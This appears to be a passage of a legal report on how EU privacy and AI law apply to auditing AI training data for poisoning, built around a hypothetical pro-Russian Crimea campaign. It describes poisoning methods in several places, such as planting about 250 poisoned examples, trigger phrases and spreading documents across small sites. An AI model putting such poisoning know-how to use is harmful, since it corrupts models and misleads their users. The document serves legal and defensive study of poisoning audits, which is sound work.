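
### Legal obligation and public task

A law that required the audit would give the developer a firmer legal basis. Article 6(1)(c) permits processing that is necessary to comply with a legal obligation, and the right to object doesn't apply to it. But a general duty to be careful is not enough, because the obligation has to come from EU or national law, which must determine the purpose of the processing.

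The AI Act is the obvious place to look for such an obligation. Its most relevant duties fall short in different ways.

| AI Act duty | Who has it | How close it comes to requiring an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance (Article 10) | Providers of high-risk systems that train models | They must examine the data for possible biases and consider its origin, but the article does not mention poisoning |
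| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Providers of high-risk systems | They must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, but can choose the measures |
| Technical documentation (Article 53 and Annex XI) | Providers of general-purpose models | They must describe the data's provenance and any measures for detecting unsuitable sources, which concerns records more than investigations |
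| Systemic risk (Article 55) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | They must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and secure it adequately, but no provision tells them to search the training data |

Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest, because it explicitly requires a response to data poisoning. A company whose AI system screens job applicants could argue that it has to search its training data after an attack. That argument would cover finding the poisoned records but not tracing the person who wrote them, which the article doesn't mention. Article 15 also applies only to high-risk systems, which most general-purpose chatbots are not, and the EU has postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems. Under Recital 63, the Act should not be treated as a legal basis for processing personal data unless it specifically provides one.

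No AI Act duty seems specific enough to serve as a legal basis for the Crimea audit. A regulator's formal demand for particular records could be specific enough to create a legal obligation. The AI Act duties can still strengthen the developer's case for legitimate interest, since a company that must manage serious risks has a good reason to find out whether someone has manipulated its model.

Article 6(1)(e) covers tasks in the public interest and the exercise of official authority. Both also need a foundation in law, so a private developer can't claim a public task just because it fights disinformation. The EDPB considers bases other than legitimate interest generally less likely to apply when private bodies scrape the web for AI training, and the same is probably true when they audit what they scraped.

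A public university whose founding law gives it a research mission might be able to rely on a public task, and a government agency with a mandate to detect foreign interference might too. The agency would have little choice, because public authorities can't use legitimate interest when performing their tasks. In *Puškár* (2017), the CJEU allowed a Slovak tax authority to keep a list of people it suspected of acting as front men for companies, provided that the law gave the authority that task, the list was necessary, and there were sufficient indications that each person belonged on it. An agency that lists suspected propagandists would presumably have to meet the same conditions. People can object to processing under this basis too.

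### What would the Digital Omnibus change?

The Digital Omnibus could make the first step of the legitimate-interest test easier. The European Commission proposed the package in November 2025 to cut companies' compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Its Article 88c would have stated in the GDPR that legitimate interest can be a basis for using personal data in AI.

In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the article as long as it came with safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026). In April, the member states opposed it outright. By June, it was missing from the Council's compromise, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings this half-year, revived it in September as Article 88bis,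 and the member states included it in the position they agreed on 21 October.

Under the agreed text, companies could rely on legitimate interest to process personal data for developing and operating an AI system or model. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that the balancing step would remain because it is part of that legal basis. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to AI processing on any legal basis.

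The article doesn't appear to mention audits, so its effect on them would depend on how courts read "development and operation". A developer that searches its training data to repair a model is arguably doing both, while a university that studies someone else's model is doing neither unless it trains its own models for the study. Tracing an account to report it to the police is also hard to describe as either.

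The article would help the developer only modestly. A precise interest in repairing a model already passes the first step of the legitimate interest test, and the developer would still have to show that the search is necessary and that the balance of interests is in its favour.

Two other changes might matter more. The Council's text would allow special-category data in AI training only if they were incidental leftovers. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if it could not, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties. A search for political comments is bound to find such data, so an auditor relying on this exception could have to delete the evidence or be unable to show it to an outside expert.

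The text would also add to the GDPR a distinction that the EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines already make. Pseudonymised data would not be personal data for an independent third party that can't identify anyone, but processors would still be subject to the GDPR.

noyb argues that the article would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. It says that the added references to the right to object and to the controller's general duties change nothing, since both apply anyway. The second point seems right. The first goes further than the text as Cornelißen describes it, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also reports that Article 6 would remain the legal basis. But a law that singles out AI as a legitimate interest could influence how regulators weigh it. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement from Europe's teaching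 unions on the September draft, expresses this worry. It also says that the draft dropped protections in the Commission's version, among them an exclusion for children.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, criticised an earlier Council draft on other grounds. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* objects to treating AI training as a purpose separate from what the system is for, because this would weaken purpose limitation. EDRi also asks the Council to reject a new exemption that would let controllers reuse their own data for research without informing people. That exemption could help an audit, since a developer studying manipulation in its users' chats currently has no comparable way to avoid warning the manipulator. EDRi fears that companies would use it for large-scale commercial reuse, and proposes limiting it to cases where informing people would seriously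 impair the research. A genuine study of poisoning could probably meet that condition.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, though Germany complained mainly about weak protection for trade secrets rather than for privacy. noyb's *KI* (2026) reports that Germany had earlier asked for tighter limits on people's rights to information and correction where AI companies are concerned.

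The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that its political groups were still far apart in October. Until the law changes, a developer that wants to search for the Crimea comments has to pass the current three-step test.

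## When may an audit identify the people behind a campaign?

An audit may identify the people behind a campaign if it needs their names for a legal claim, or if national law authorises the work. Researchers and journalists also have some latitude. For everyone else, it is much harder to justify tracing the account or the named person, the last two of the five levels of tracing, than finding the text. Attaching a name to a comment about Crimea creates a record of that person's politics and possibly an accusation of a crime. The GDPR has a separate rule for each, and passing the balancing test for legitimate interest does not satisfy either rule.

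### Political opinions and accusations of crime

Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions, even indirectly. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the CJEU held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a list of accounts that posted the Crimea comment can reveal their owners' political opinions, even if the list doesn't label anyone "pro-Russian".

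In its 2023 judgment on Meta, the CJEU said that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the controller was trying to obtain it. This weakens the argument that paid propaganda is different because a hired commenter may not believe what they write. An auditor also can't tell hired commenters from sincere ones until the investigation is over.

Article 10, which covers data on criminal convictions and offences, matters less often because people in most of the EU may legally publish one-sided opinions about Crimea. An auditor can report that someone posted 40 identical comments without alleging a crime, but may be alleging one by adding that the same person broke into a server to plant them or worked for an agency under EU sanctions.

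The distinction is harder to make in election campaigns. France's electoral code punishes some attempts to use information to manipulate a vote, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 58* (2026), the record of a hearing in the lower house of the French parliament. A note accusing a named person of manipulating the debate before a French election could therefore fall under Article 10.

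In *GC and Others* (2019), the CJEU treated information about a criminal investigation or trial as offence data even if the proceedings never established that the person had committed the offence. It is less clear whether an auditor's private suspicion counts. A cautious auditor would record what an account did and leave it to a lawyer or prosecutor to say whether that was a crime.

### Why the rule for accidental collection doesn't help

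Web crawls contain many political posts. The EDPB's draft on web scraping partly explains why developers can still train on them, drawing on *GC and Others*. In that case, four people had asked Google to remove search results about them, including links to reports of a conviction for sexual assaults on children. The CJEU refused to exempt search engines from Articles 9 and 10, but held that the prohibition applied to Google only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google had to check a result when someone complained about it, but it didn't have to vet every page in advance.

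The EDPB thinks this reasoning can extend to scraping for AI training under four conditions:

- The processing resembles what a search engine does.
- The developer collects special-category data only incidentally and residually, and never intentionally.
- The developer can't easily tell whether the data include such material, and so can't prevent its collection.
- The developer does what it can to prevent the collection and spread of such data.

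"Incidental and residual" data are data that the developer doesn't want but that get through its filters. To meet the fourth condition, the developer has to filter before collection, delete any such data it later identifies, make the model resist attempts to extract them, and monitor the model's answers after release. If someone asks for deletion and plausibly shows that the data are of a protected kind, the developer should delete them.

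A deliberate search for political material fails the second condition because the auditor intends to find it. After the search, the third condition also fails because the developer knows which posts are political and, under the draft, has to delete them.

In *GC and Others*, Google indexed pages without choosing their subject. People often use search engines to find political material, but the users choose what to look for. Unlike Google, a developer that investigates comments about Crimea has chosen the subject itself. An auditor who searches for a meaningless trigger phrase is closer to Google's position. If the search happens to return a post about someone's illness, the auditor wasn't looking for it and can delete it.

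### Which exceptions could apply

An auditor who wants political material needs one of the exceptions listed in Article 9(2). One covers data that the person has manifestly made public. A columnist who argues under their own name that Crimea is Russian has made that opinion public, and an auditor may note it. Someone who comments under a nickname has published the opinion without revealing that it is theirs. If the auditor uses an email address to link the nickname to a real name, the exception covers the comment but probably not the link.

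One public statement does not give others permission to use the rest of a person's data. In 2024, the CJEU ruled that Meta could not use other data about the sexual orientation of Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy campaigner, for advertising just because he had mentioned it at a public event. An auditor should be equally careful not to treat one political comment as permission to infer the writer's politics from the accounts they follow.

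The exception for legal claims is probably more useful to a developer, because it covers identifying the defendant as well as keeping the evidence. But the developer must be able to describe a claim, and it may not have one. For example, somebody who posts a comment on a newspaper's website has no contract with the company whose crawler copies the comment. The newspaper might have a better case, because its terms may forbid fake accounts. The developer's position is stronger when it has a claim against its own users, who have accepted its terms, or when a customer sues it over a poisoned model.

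Article 10 has no exception for legal claims, but French and Belgian law let companies process offence data for their own litigation. A developer that works across the EU has to check each country's law.

Two other exceptions in Article 9 also depend on legislation. The exception for substantial public interest requires an EU or national law that is proportionate and protects the people concerned. The research exception requires a law too, even when the purpose limitation rule allows a university to reuse the data.

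Article 85 requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and they can exempt journalism from many of the rules. These exemptions protect work like that of the reporters who linked a nickname in the Moscow agency's files to a Kremlin official, but they don't normally cover a developer's security team.

### The EU DisinfoLab case

In *Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (2022), Belgium's privacy regulator, the Autorité de protection des données, applied many of these rules to a real investigation by EU DisinfoLab, a small Belgian non-profit that studies disinformation. In July 2018, French Twitter filled with posts about the Benalla affair, a scandal over an aide to President Macron. A small number of accounts produced much of this traffic, and EU DisinfoLab wanted to know whether the accounts belonged to activists or were part of a disinformation campaign.

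Nicolas Vanderbiest, an unpaid co-founder of the organisation, collected the tweets with a commercial tool. The study used data on 55,000 users and sorted more than 3,300 accounts into four political groups, which were roughly conservative sovereigntists close to the Republicans, the National Rally, France Unbowed, and a mixture of the media and Macron's party. The France Unbowed group overlapped with the others and contained some false positives. The study also drew on earlier work about accounts supposedly close to the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik.

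Before the study was published, critics demanded to see the evidence. On 5 August, Vanderbiest tweeted a link to two spreadsheets without asking EU DisinfoLab. The organisation posted its own files on 7 August and published the study the next day. The files contained Twitter names, some of which were people's real names, and labels marking certain users as Russophile. They also contained users' own profile descriptions, a few of which mentioned religion or sexual orientation. More than 240 people complained, most of them to the CNIL in France.

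The Belgian authority assessed the analysis and the publication separately.

| Issue | Analysing the tweets | Publishing the files |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No breach found | Unlawful, because less intrusive options existed and the users' interests outweighed the publishers' |
| Political data (Article 9) | Counted as political profiling, but no breach found | Unlawful, because the publishers showed no exception |
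| Informing people | Lawful without individual notice, thanks to the journalism exemption | Unlawful, because no exemption applied |
| Risk assessment | Unlawful, because EU DisinfoLab had not done one | Not a separate finding |
| Security | Unlawful, because EU DisinfoLab did not pseudonymise the files or keep them under its control | Unlawful, because anyone with the link could open them |

EU DisinfoLab claimed to be doing both research and journalism. The authority refused the research exemption because the organisation had no record of its processing and no public privacy policy. Five press interviews that mentioned the coming study did not make up for this. The authority accepted the journalism exemption because warning the users could have compromised the study. That part of the ruling is less useful to auditors now, because it rested on an older Belgian law and the current one reserves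 the exemption for people who hold themselves to rules of journalistic ethics.

The authority found several faults in how EU DisinfoLab did the analysis. It did not condemn the political classification itself, but it never said which Article 9 exception allowed it, so the decision offers only limited reassurance to an auditor who wants to sort accounts by politics.

The Autorité de protection des données was much stricter about publication. It agreed that EU DisinfoLab could legitimately want to defend its work and invite other researchers to check it. But it said the organisation could have pseudonymised the files and given access on request to researchers and accredited journalists, as promised in the study. The authority also wondered whether a clearer explanation of the method would have satisfied the critics without any raw data.

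EU DisinfoLab argued that Twitter names were already pseudonyms, which the users had chosen. The authority rejected this because the organisation had taken no measures of its own and had not assessed how easily someone could identify the people behind the names. The organisation also pointed out that Twitter's terms described posts as public and mentioned reuse for research. The authority thought that people who displayed their politics could expect others to comment on them, but that users could not foresee a label such as "Russophile". EU DisinfoLab also could not claim a public-interest task, because no law had given it one.

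The authority first proposed a warning and a reprimand, but the CNIL objected and asked for a fine. The two regulators settled on fines of €2,700 for EU DisinfoLab and €1,200 for Vanderbiest, with a reprimand for each. The fines were small partly because Belgium had not yet written its own rules for journalism and research under the GDPR, and partly because both defendants had reacted quickly. In September 2018, EU DisinfoLab had the data destroyed under a bailiff's supervision. It lost some credit by sending the inspectors undated compliance documents it had written after the events.

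### What France allows a state agency to do

VIGINUM, a French government agency that looks for foreign influence campaigns, has a legal authority that EU DisinfoLab lacked. France set up the agency by decree in July 2021. A second decree that December, issued after the CNIL had given its opinion, authorised it to process personal data automatically to identify foreign digital interference (Confrontations Europe, 2024).

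The decree defines such interference narrowly. In the wording reproduced in an earlier Assemblée nationale record, the operation must involve a foreign state or another foreign entity and aim to spread manifestly false or misleading claims that could harm France's fundamental interests. The spreading must be deliberate, massive, and artificial or automated. A French citizen who sincerely posts that Crimea is Russian falls outside the definition.

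VIGINUM may use only open sources and does not have the legal powers of an intelligence service. Roche told the Assemblée nationale that VIGINUM's main job is to expose the technical infrastructure that foreign actors use to pose as ordinary participants in French debate. Until early 2026, it could collect data only from social networks with more than 5 million unique visitors a month. Because some campaigns begin on tiny platforms, the government merged the two decrees into one and dropped this threshold, with the CNIL's approval.

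The new decree also slightly extended how long VIGINUM may keep data, because foreign actors now build networks meant to last. To compensate, the government gave the agency's ethics and scientific committee more power to supervise VIGINUM's daily work, including what it collects. The committee now publishes an opinion on VIGINUM's annual report.

A developer can't rely on VIGINUM's decree, which authorises only that agency and was not written for training data. But the developer could copy the agency's method and look for signs of coordination, such as identical timing or shared infrastructure, before looking at anyone's opinions. This evidence is also more useful in court than proof that someone favours Russia.

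### Getting a name from someone else

The developer rarely has the names of the people behind a campaign. Suppose it has traced 280 comments to 12 accounts on the regional newspaper's website and believes it has a legal claim against whoever ran them. The newspaper has the accounts' email and IP addresses, and an internet provider can match the IP addresses to customers.

Two CJEU judgments deal with such requests. In *Rīgas satiksme* (2017), a taxi passenger in Riga opened a door into a passing trolleybus. The transport company asked the police for the passenger's details so it could sue. The police gave the name but refused to give the identity number and address. The Court held that wanting to sue someone who has damaged your property is a legitimate interest, and that a name alone may not identify a person well enough to sue them. EU data protection law therefore allowed the police to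 disclose more, but did not oblige them to.

*M.I.C.M.* (2021) is closer to an online campaign. A company that held rights in pornographic films had collected the IP addresses of people who shared them on a peer-to-peer network. It asked Telenet, a Belgian internet provider, for the customers' names and addresses. The Court said that the GDPR did not in principle rule out either the collection or the disclosure. But the request had to be justified, proportionate and not abusive, and the disclosure needed a basis in national law. The Belgian court had to check whether the company meant to sue or only to frighten people into paying settlements.

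Asking about the 12 accounts is much more proportionate than asking about every commenter who mentioned Crimea. But the developer is in a weaker position than the film company, because EU copyright law gives rights holders a way to get information about infringers and there is no equivalent for poisoned training data. The newspaper may decline to help unless a national court orders it to. By making the request, the developer would also disclose to the newspaper or the provider that it suspects a particular person of propaganda, so it needs the legal claims exception for that disclosure too.

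A developer that suspects a crime can report it. Under Recital 50 of the GDPR, a company has a legitimate interest in passing on data about possible criminal acts to the authorities in individual cases. The police can then demand records using legal powers that no company has. But in the 2023 Meta case, the CJEU held that a private company could not, in principle, justify its processing by a general aim of helping the police to prevent and detect crime. A developer can therefore send the police a file on one attack, but would struggle to justify building a database of suspects in case the police ask for it.

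### Employees, contractors and data labellers

Sometimes the suspect works for the developer. If someone added 250 poisoned examples to a fine-tuning set, the developer may be able to tell from its access logs which employee's account changed the file and when. Tracing the change this way takes few steps, but employment law matters as well as privacy law.

Article 88 lets member states adopt more specific rules for employees' data, through legislation or collective agreements. These rules differ between countries, but all must protect workers' dignity and rights, particularly where an employer monitors them. In Germany, the Federal Data Protection Act lets an employer use an employee's data to investigate a crime at work only if documented facts point to that employee and the investigation isn't disproportionate. A works council also has a say in introducing technology that can monitor staff.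 A developer with offices in Berlin and Dublin may therefore need two procedures for the same logs.

The European Court of Human Rights has set some outer limits on how employers may monitor staff. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), it found in favour of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages, because the Romanian courts had not properly examined whether he had been warned or whether the company could have used less intrusive means. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), it accepted hidden cameras in a supermarket whose manager had good reason to suspect serious theft.

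For a poisoning case, this suggests starting with the damaged file. The investigators can list the accounts that changed the 250 examples and examine the activity on those accounts around that time. They should not read the whole company's messages to see who sympathises with Russia. They also should not assume that an account's owner made the changes, since an attacker may have stolen a colleague's password.

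It is harder to tell which rules protect data labellers, who write examples or rate a model's answers. Many are freelancers, and national law determines whether the employment rules cover them. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, protects people who work through digital platforms even if they are self-employed. It forbids platforms from using automated monitoring to infer workers' political opinions. Many labellers live outside the EU, but the GDPR can still protect them if the company examines their data through an establishment in the EU.

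Suppose rater 17 prefers the Russian account of Crimea in 48 of 50 comparisons, while the other raters each do so in about five. The developer can find this pattern and remove the ratings with the names replaced by numbers. Rater 17 may have taken a bribe, but may also have misread the instructions, clicked through the task too fast or given an honest opinion. Control questions on unrelated subjects would help to rule out carelessness. The developer should ask the platform for a name only if it still has reason to suspect manipulation and intends to do something that requires a name, such as ending a contract.

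### The harm of naming the wrong person

Even a fairly accurate test will accuse many innocent people if few of the people it examines are guilty. Suppose that 100 of 55,000 accounts belong to hired operators, and that a test catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 95 operators and 549 ordinary users:

$$\frac{549}{95 + 549} \approx 85\%$$

About 85% of the flagged accounts would be innocent. The auditor can lower that share by requiring several independent signs, such as identical text and shared infrastructure, though a group of friends who copy and paste the same slogan may show both.

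Some campaigns also try to get the wrong person blamed. According to the Assemblée nationale record, a state could use APT31, known as a Chinese hacking operation, to make China look responsible. Someone poisoning training data could likewise write under a real dissident's name, or copy an exile group's phrases, so that an auditor blames the dissident or the group.

The damage depends heavily on who is wrongly accused. A German pensioner labelled a Russian agent might lose friends or a job. A Russian exile who quotes state television to mock it could face something worse if the investigation's files reach Moscow, because a list linking their nickname to their real name would be valuable to the government they criticise. Investigators can't recover a list once it has leaked. The Belgian authority noted in 2022 that EU DisinfoLab's data were still circulating online, more than three years after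 the organisation had destroyed its copies.

If a campaign is left unattributed, its operators can start again under new account names, and readers may blame the newspaper whose comment section the operators used. But a public report can often name the agency, website or state behind a campaign, none of which has rights under the GDPR, and give individuals' names only to a court or the police. The case for publishing a person's name is strongest for someone with public power, such as an official who directed the campaign, and weakest for a commenter paid per post.

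## Who outside the company may examine training data under EU law?

No outsider has a general right under EU law to examine the training data of a general-purpose AI model. Privacy regulators have the widest powers, but can use them only to enforce privacy law. The European Commission can demand information about the data, and probably extracts from it. Independent researchers mostly depend on the developer to grant access voluntarily, and a hired auditor sees what the developer agrees to show.

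### Hired auditors

The developer of the chatbot with the Crimea problem might hire a security firm to search its 2024 crawl. The contract would give the firm access, but whether the firm is a processor depends on who actually decides why and how the data is processed, not on what the contract calls it.

The EDPB's guidelines on controllers and processors give the example of an accounting firm that audits a client's books. The firm is a controller if it follows the laws on auditing and decides which data it needs and how long to keep them, but a processor if no law sets out its duties and the client gives it very detailed instructions. EU law doesn't yet define the duties of a training-data auditor, so a security firm that runs an agreed list of searches is probably a processor.

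A firm acting as a processor is in a simpler position because it works under the developer's legal basis and doesn't need its own. Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract that binds the firm's staff to confidentiality and bars the firm from hiring subcontractors without the developer's permission. The contract must also let the developer choose whether the firm deletes or returns the data when the work ends. If the firm concludes that the developer ignored warnings about a poisoned source, the developer can therefore tell the firm to delete the comments that prove this. The firm could still keep notes without personal data, such as most domain names and crawl dates.

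An auditor who is a controller can decide what data to keep, but needs a legal basis for keeping it and an Article 9 exception for political posts. The auditor must also inform the people in the data or have a reason not to. If the auditor and the developer are joint controllers, they must agree on who answers requests from those people.

### When access from abroad is a transfer

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, giving a separate organisation in such a country remote access to the data also counts as a transfer. For example, a developer makes a transfer if it lets a firm in Boston read crawled comments stored on a server in Dublin, even if the firm copies nothing. Remote access by one of the developer's own employees on a business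 trip to Boston is not a transfer, because the employee belongs to the same organisation.

Keeping the data in the US may not avoid the GDPR's rules on international transfers. Under the EDPB's interpretation, a US developer that is subject to the GDPR for its training data also seems to make a transfer when it gives those data to a US auditor.

The developer can transfer the data if the Commission has found that the other country protects personal data adequately, as it has for Japan. US companies can receive data by joining a certification scheme, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, but US universities generally can't join, because the scheme relies on agencies that regulate businesses. A developer that wants to work with a US university would normally sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses with it and check whether US law could undermine them. It may be easier to have the researchers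 examine the data in Dublin.

### What the public summary would show a researcher

A researcher with no contract can start with the summary of training content that Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires. The summary must be "sufficiently detailed", but according to a recital it should be broad rather than technically detailed, mainly so that copyright holders and others can enforce their rights. The Commission's template requires developers to name the large public datasets they used, describe their crawlers and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Small companies can list fewer domains.

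OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 names Common Crawl, so a researcher tracing the Crimea comment could search that archive for the campaign's phrases. But a match wouldn't show whether the comment passed OpenAI's filters, and like the other summaries, OpenAI's names no individual websites.

Even a perfect summary would not help much more, because ranking sites by volume favours large ones. A regional newspaper could easily fall outside the top 10%, and an attacker who needs only 250 documents can spread them over 250 small sites. Developers also have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, which may well include a model trained on a 2024 crawl.

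To see more than the summary, a researcher has to ask the developer, which can refuse for any reason. The exceptions are open training sets, such as those for the OLMo models, which researchers can study without permission.

### Researchers' right to platform data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to see internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, defined as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, such as harm to elections or public debate, or what the company does about them.

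Researchers apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. To pass vetting, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must also show that they need the data and can protect it, and promise to publish their results free of charge.

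If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. A platform that asks for changes must propose an alternative. Under detailed rules the Commission adopted in 2025, the coordinator can require the researcher to work in a secure processing environment, where they can analyse the data but can't freely take copies away.

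If the Crimea campaign also posted on a very large social network, a vetted researcher could ask for the accounts' login times or shared devices, evidence that a web crawl never captures and no AI developer has. The right doesn't cover the newspaper's comment section, because the newspaper is far too small, and it doesn't cover a model that someone trained on either site. Even if the Commission designated a chatbot as a very large search engine, the researcher would have to argue that the training sets were necessary for studying a risk of the service, because Article 40 doesn't mention them.

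Vetted researchers must still comply with privacy law. They are controllers because they choose the purpose of their study. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), final since September, say that platforms will probably have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people, when they identify systemic risks. A researcher who wants to sort accounts by their politics will probably need one too, since EU DisinfoLab broke the law by not doing one.

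### What the Commission can demand

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Its powers under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act became enforceable on 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The wording of Articles 91 and 92 makes it doubtful that the Commission can demand a whole training set.

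| AI Act provision | Who can use it | What it covers | Does it reach the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary (Article 53(1)(d)) | Anyone | A general account of the sources | No |
| Technical documentation (Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI) | AI Office and national authorities, on request | The type and provenance of the data, and how the developer obtained, selected and filtered them | Only a description |
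| Request for information (Article 91) | Commission | The documentation, plus any additional information necessary to assess compliance | Probably extracts, though the article doesn't mention data sets |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | AI Office and independent experts whom the Commission appoints | The model, through an interface or other technical means, including source code | Not expressly |
| Market surveillance (Article 74(12)) | National authorities | Documentation and data sets for high-risk systems | Yes, in full where necessary |

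Article 74(12), in the last row, is the best argument against reading the other powers broadly. When legislators wanted an authority to see training data, they explicitly named "training, validation and testing data sets", and only for high-risk systems. If one company makes both the model and the chatbot, the AI Office also has market surveillance powers over the chatbot, but Article 74(12) wouldn't apply unless the chatbot counted as high-risk.

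"Any additional information" in Article 91 is broad enough to include some of the training data. If the AI Office doubted a developer's documentation of its crawl, it could reasonably ask for every page collected from ten particular domains. A request for all 3 billion documents would be much harder to defend, because Article 78 limits authorities to strictly necessary data.

The Commission would also need a reason to investigate the Crimea answers, since a pro-Russian slant doesn't in itself break the AI Act. For the most capable models, it could cite the duty in Article 55 to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's code of practice for these models lists harmful manipulation among those risks. For a less capable model, it would probably need to suspect a fault in the documentation or the summary. It can evaluate a model under Article 92 only if the information it has requested is insufficient,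 or if it is investigating systemic risks.

So far, the Commission's questions seem to have been about safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about them.

A formal request legally obliges the developer to hand over the personal data it specifies. The informal "structured dialogue" that may come first creates no such obligation, so a careful developer would wait for the formal request before sending anyone's comments to the Commission. The Commission must then protect the data under a separate regulation for EU institutions, which closely resembles the GDPR. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces that regulation.

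### What privacy regulators can see

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a privacy regulator can conduct data protection audits and access all the personal data and other information it needs for its tasks. It can also enter a company's premises, subject to national procedural rules. If the regulator needed to search an entire dataset to check whether a crawl was legal, the developer would have to allow it. The AI Act does not give anyone comparable access to the training data of an ordinary chatbot.

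But a privacy regulator enforces privacy law. It could investigate whether the developer collected political posts unlawfully or whether a backdoor exposed personal data, though it has no mandate to find out why a chatbot generates claims that Crimea is Russian.

The two questions overlap when propaganda attacks a particular person. Suppose the model repeats the false accusation against the Ukrainian official. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the official to any available information about the source of their personal data, if the developer didn't collect the data from them. If the developer refuses, the official can complain to a regulator, which can examine the training data directly. This is one of the few ways an outsider can force a developer to disclose where its data came from, but it works only for text about the person who asks, and only if the developer still has the record.

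Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead regulator for many large technology companies. On 4 December, it announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that it had been in contact with several global companies in recent weeks about these tools and related model training. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews five years of its AI supervision. Its observations on the technology have headings such as transparency, legal basis, minimisation and children, but none for poisoning or provenance.

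If the Irish regulator came across signs of a campaign, it might not be free to tell the AI Office, because its staff have a duty of professional secrecy. The EDPB wrote to the Commission on 12 November about the need for a legal basis for regulators in different fields to exchange information, and on 2 December it published the final version of its *Template for Cross-Regulatory Cooperation Agreements*. Such an agreement can settle who contacts whom, but it can't authorise an exchange that the law doesn't allow.

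Joint guidelines from the EDPB and the Commission on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together could clear up some of this, but they are late. In October 2025, the EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting* page said that work with the AI Office was under way. A month later, Bertuzzi and Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year* that the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) expected them early in 2026. In January, the EDPB and EDPS promised them for later in the year. Around June, Roccia wrote in *A view from Brussels* that a draft could come soon and the final text by the end of 2026. No draft seems to have appeared by early December, and Pliauškaitė's round-up of November's developments, *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, does not mention one.

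The guidelines may contain little about audits for poisoning. *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a set of slides by Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia from a 2026 conference, lists the guidelines' topics as transparency, risk assessments, accountability and responsibility in the supply chain, bias detection, and AI decision-making. A section on supply chains could at least clarify what a developer must find out about a dataset it buys.

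### Can pseudonymised data fall outside the GDPR?

A developer may be able to avoid many of these rules by pseudonymising its data before an outsider sees them. The CJEU accepted in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, September 2025) that this can work in some cases.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017 and later invited its former shareholders and creditors to comment. The SRB sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key linking the codes to the names. Several people complained that the SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte.

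The Court held that a personal opinion relates to the person who expresses it, so the comments were about their authors. But it also held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which could still identify the authors. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no realistic way of identifying the authors, even by combining the comments with other information. The SRB's duty to tell people about recipients arose when it collected the comments, so that duty didn't depend on whether Deloitte could later identify the authors.

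If a developer gave a university coded comments about Crimea, the university might be in Deloitte's position and have no GDPR duties for the comments. The developer would still need a legal basis for sharing them and, as the EDPB points out in its draft guidelines on anonymisation, for removing the names. As with keyed hashes, a hired auditor who acts as a processor would not get the same relief, because the developer can still identify people.

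One weakness of the comparison is that Banco Popular's shareholders sent their comments privately to an agency, while people whose comments appear in a web crawl posted them on the internet, often next to a user name.

### When a quoted sentence leads to its author

The EDPB's draft contains three criteria for deciding whether data are anonymous. Data can safely count as anonymous if they pass all three, but need further analysis if they fail any. Comments from a web crawl will usually fail at least two.

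No Record Isolation means the data contain no unique combination of details about one person. A record includes everything the data are known to contain about the same person, so all the posts marked "account 7" form one record. Two people rarely write the same 30 words by chance, so even one original comment is normally unique.

The No Linkage criterion concerns whether records can be matched with other data on the same person. The EDPB considers it likely to be met if the information has not been recorded elsewhere, but a scraped comment always has been, on the site it was copied from. If the auditor pastes a sentence from the comment into a search engine, they may find the newspaper's page, with the user name beside the comment. The EDPB lists a web search among the means of identifying someone.

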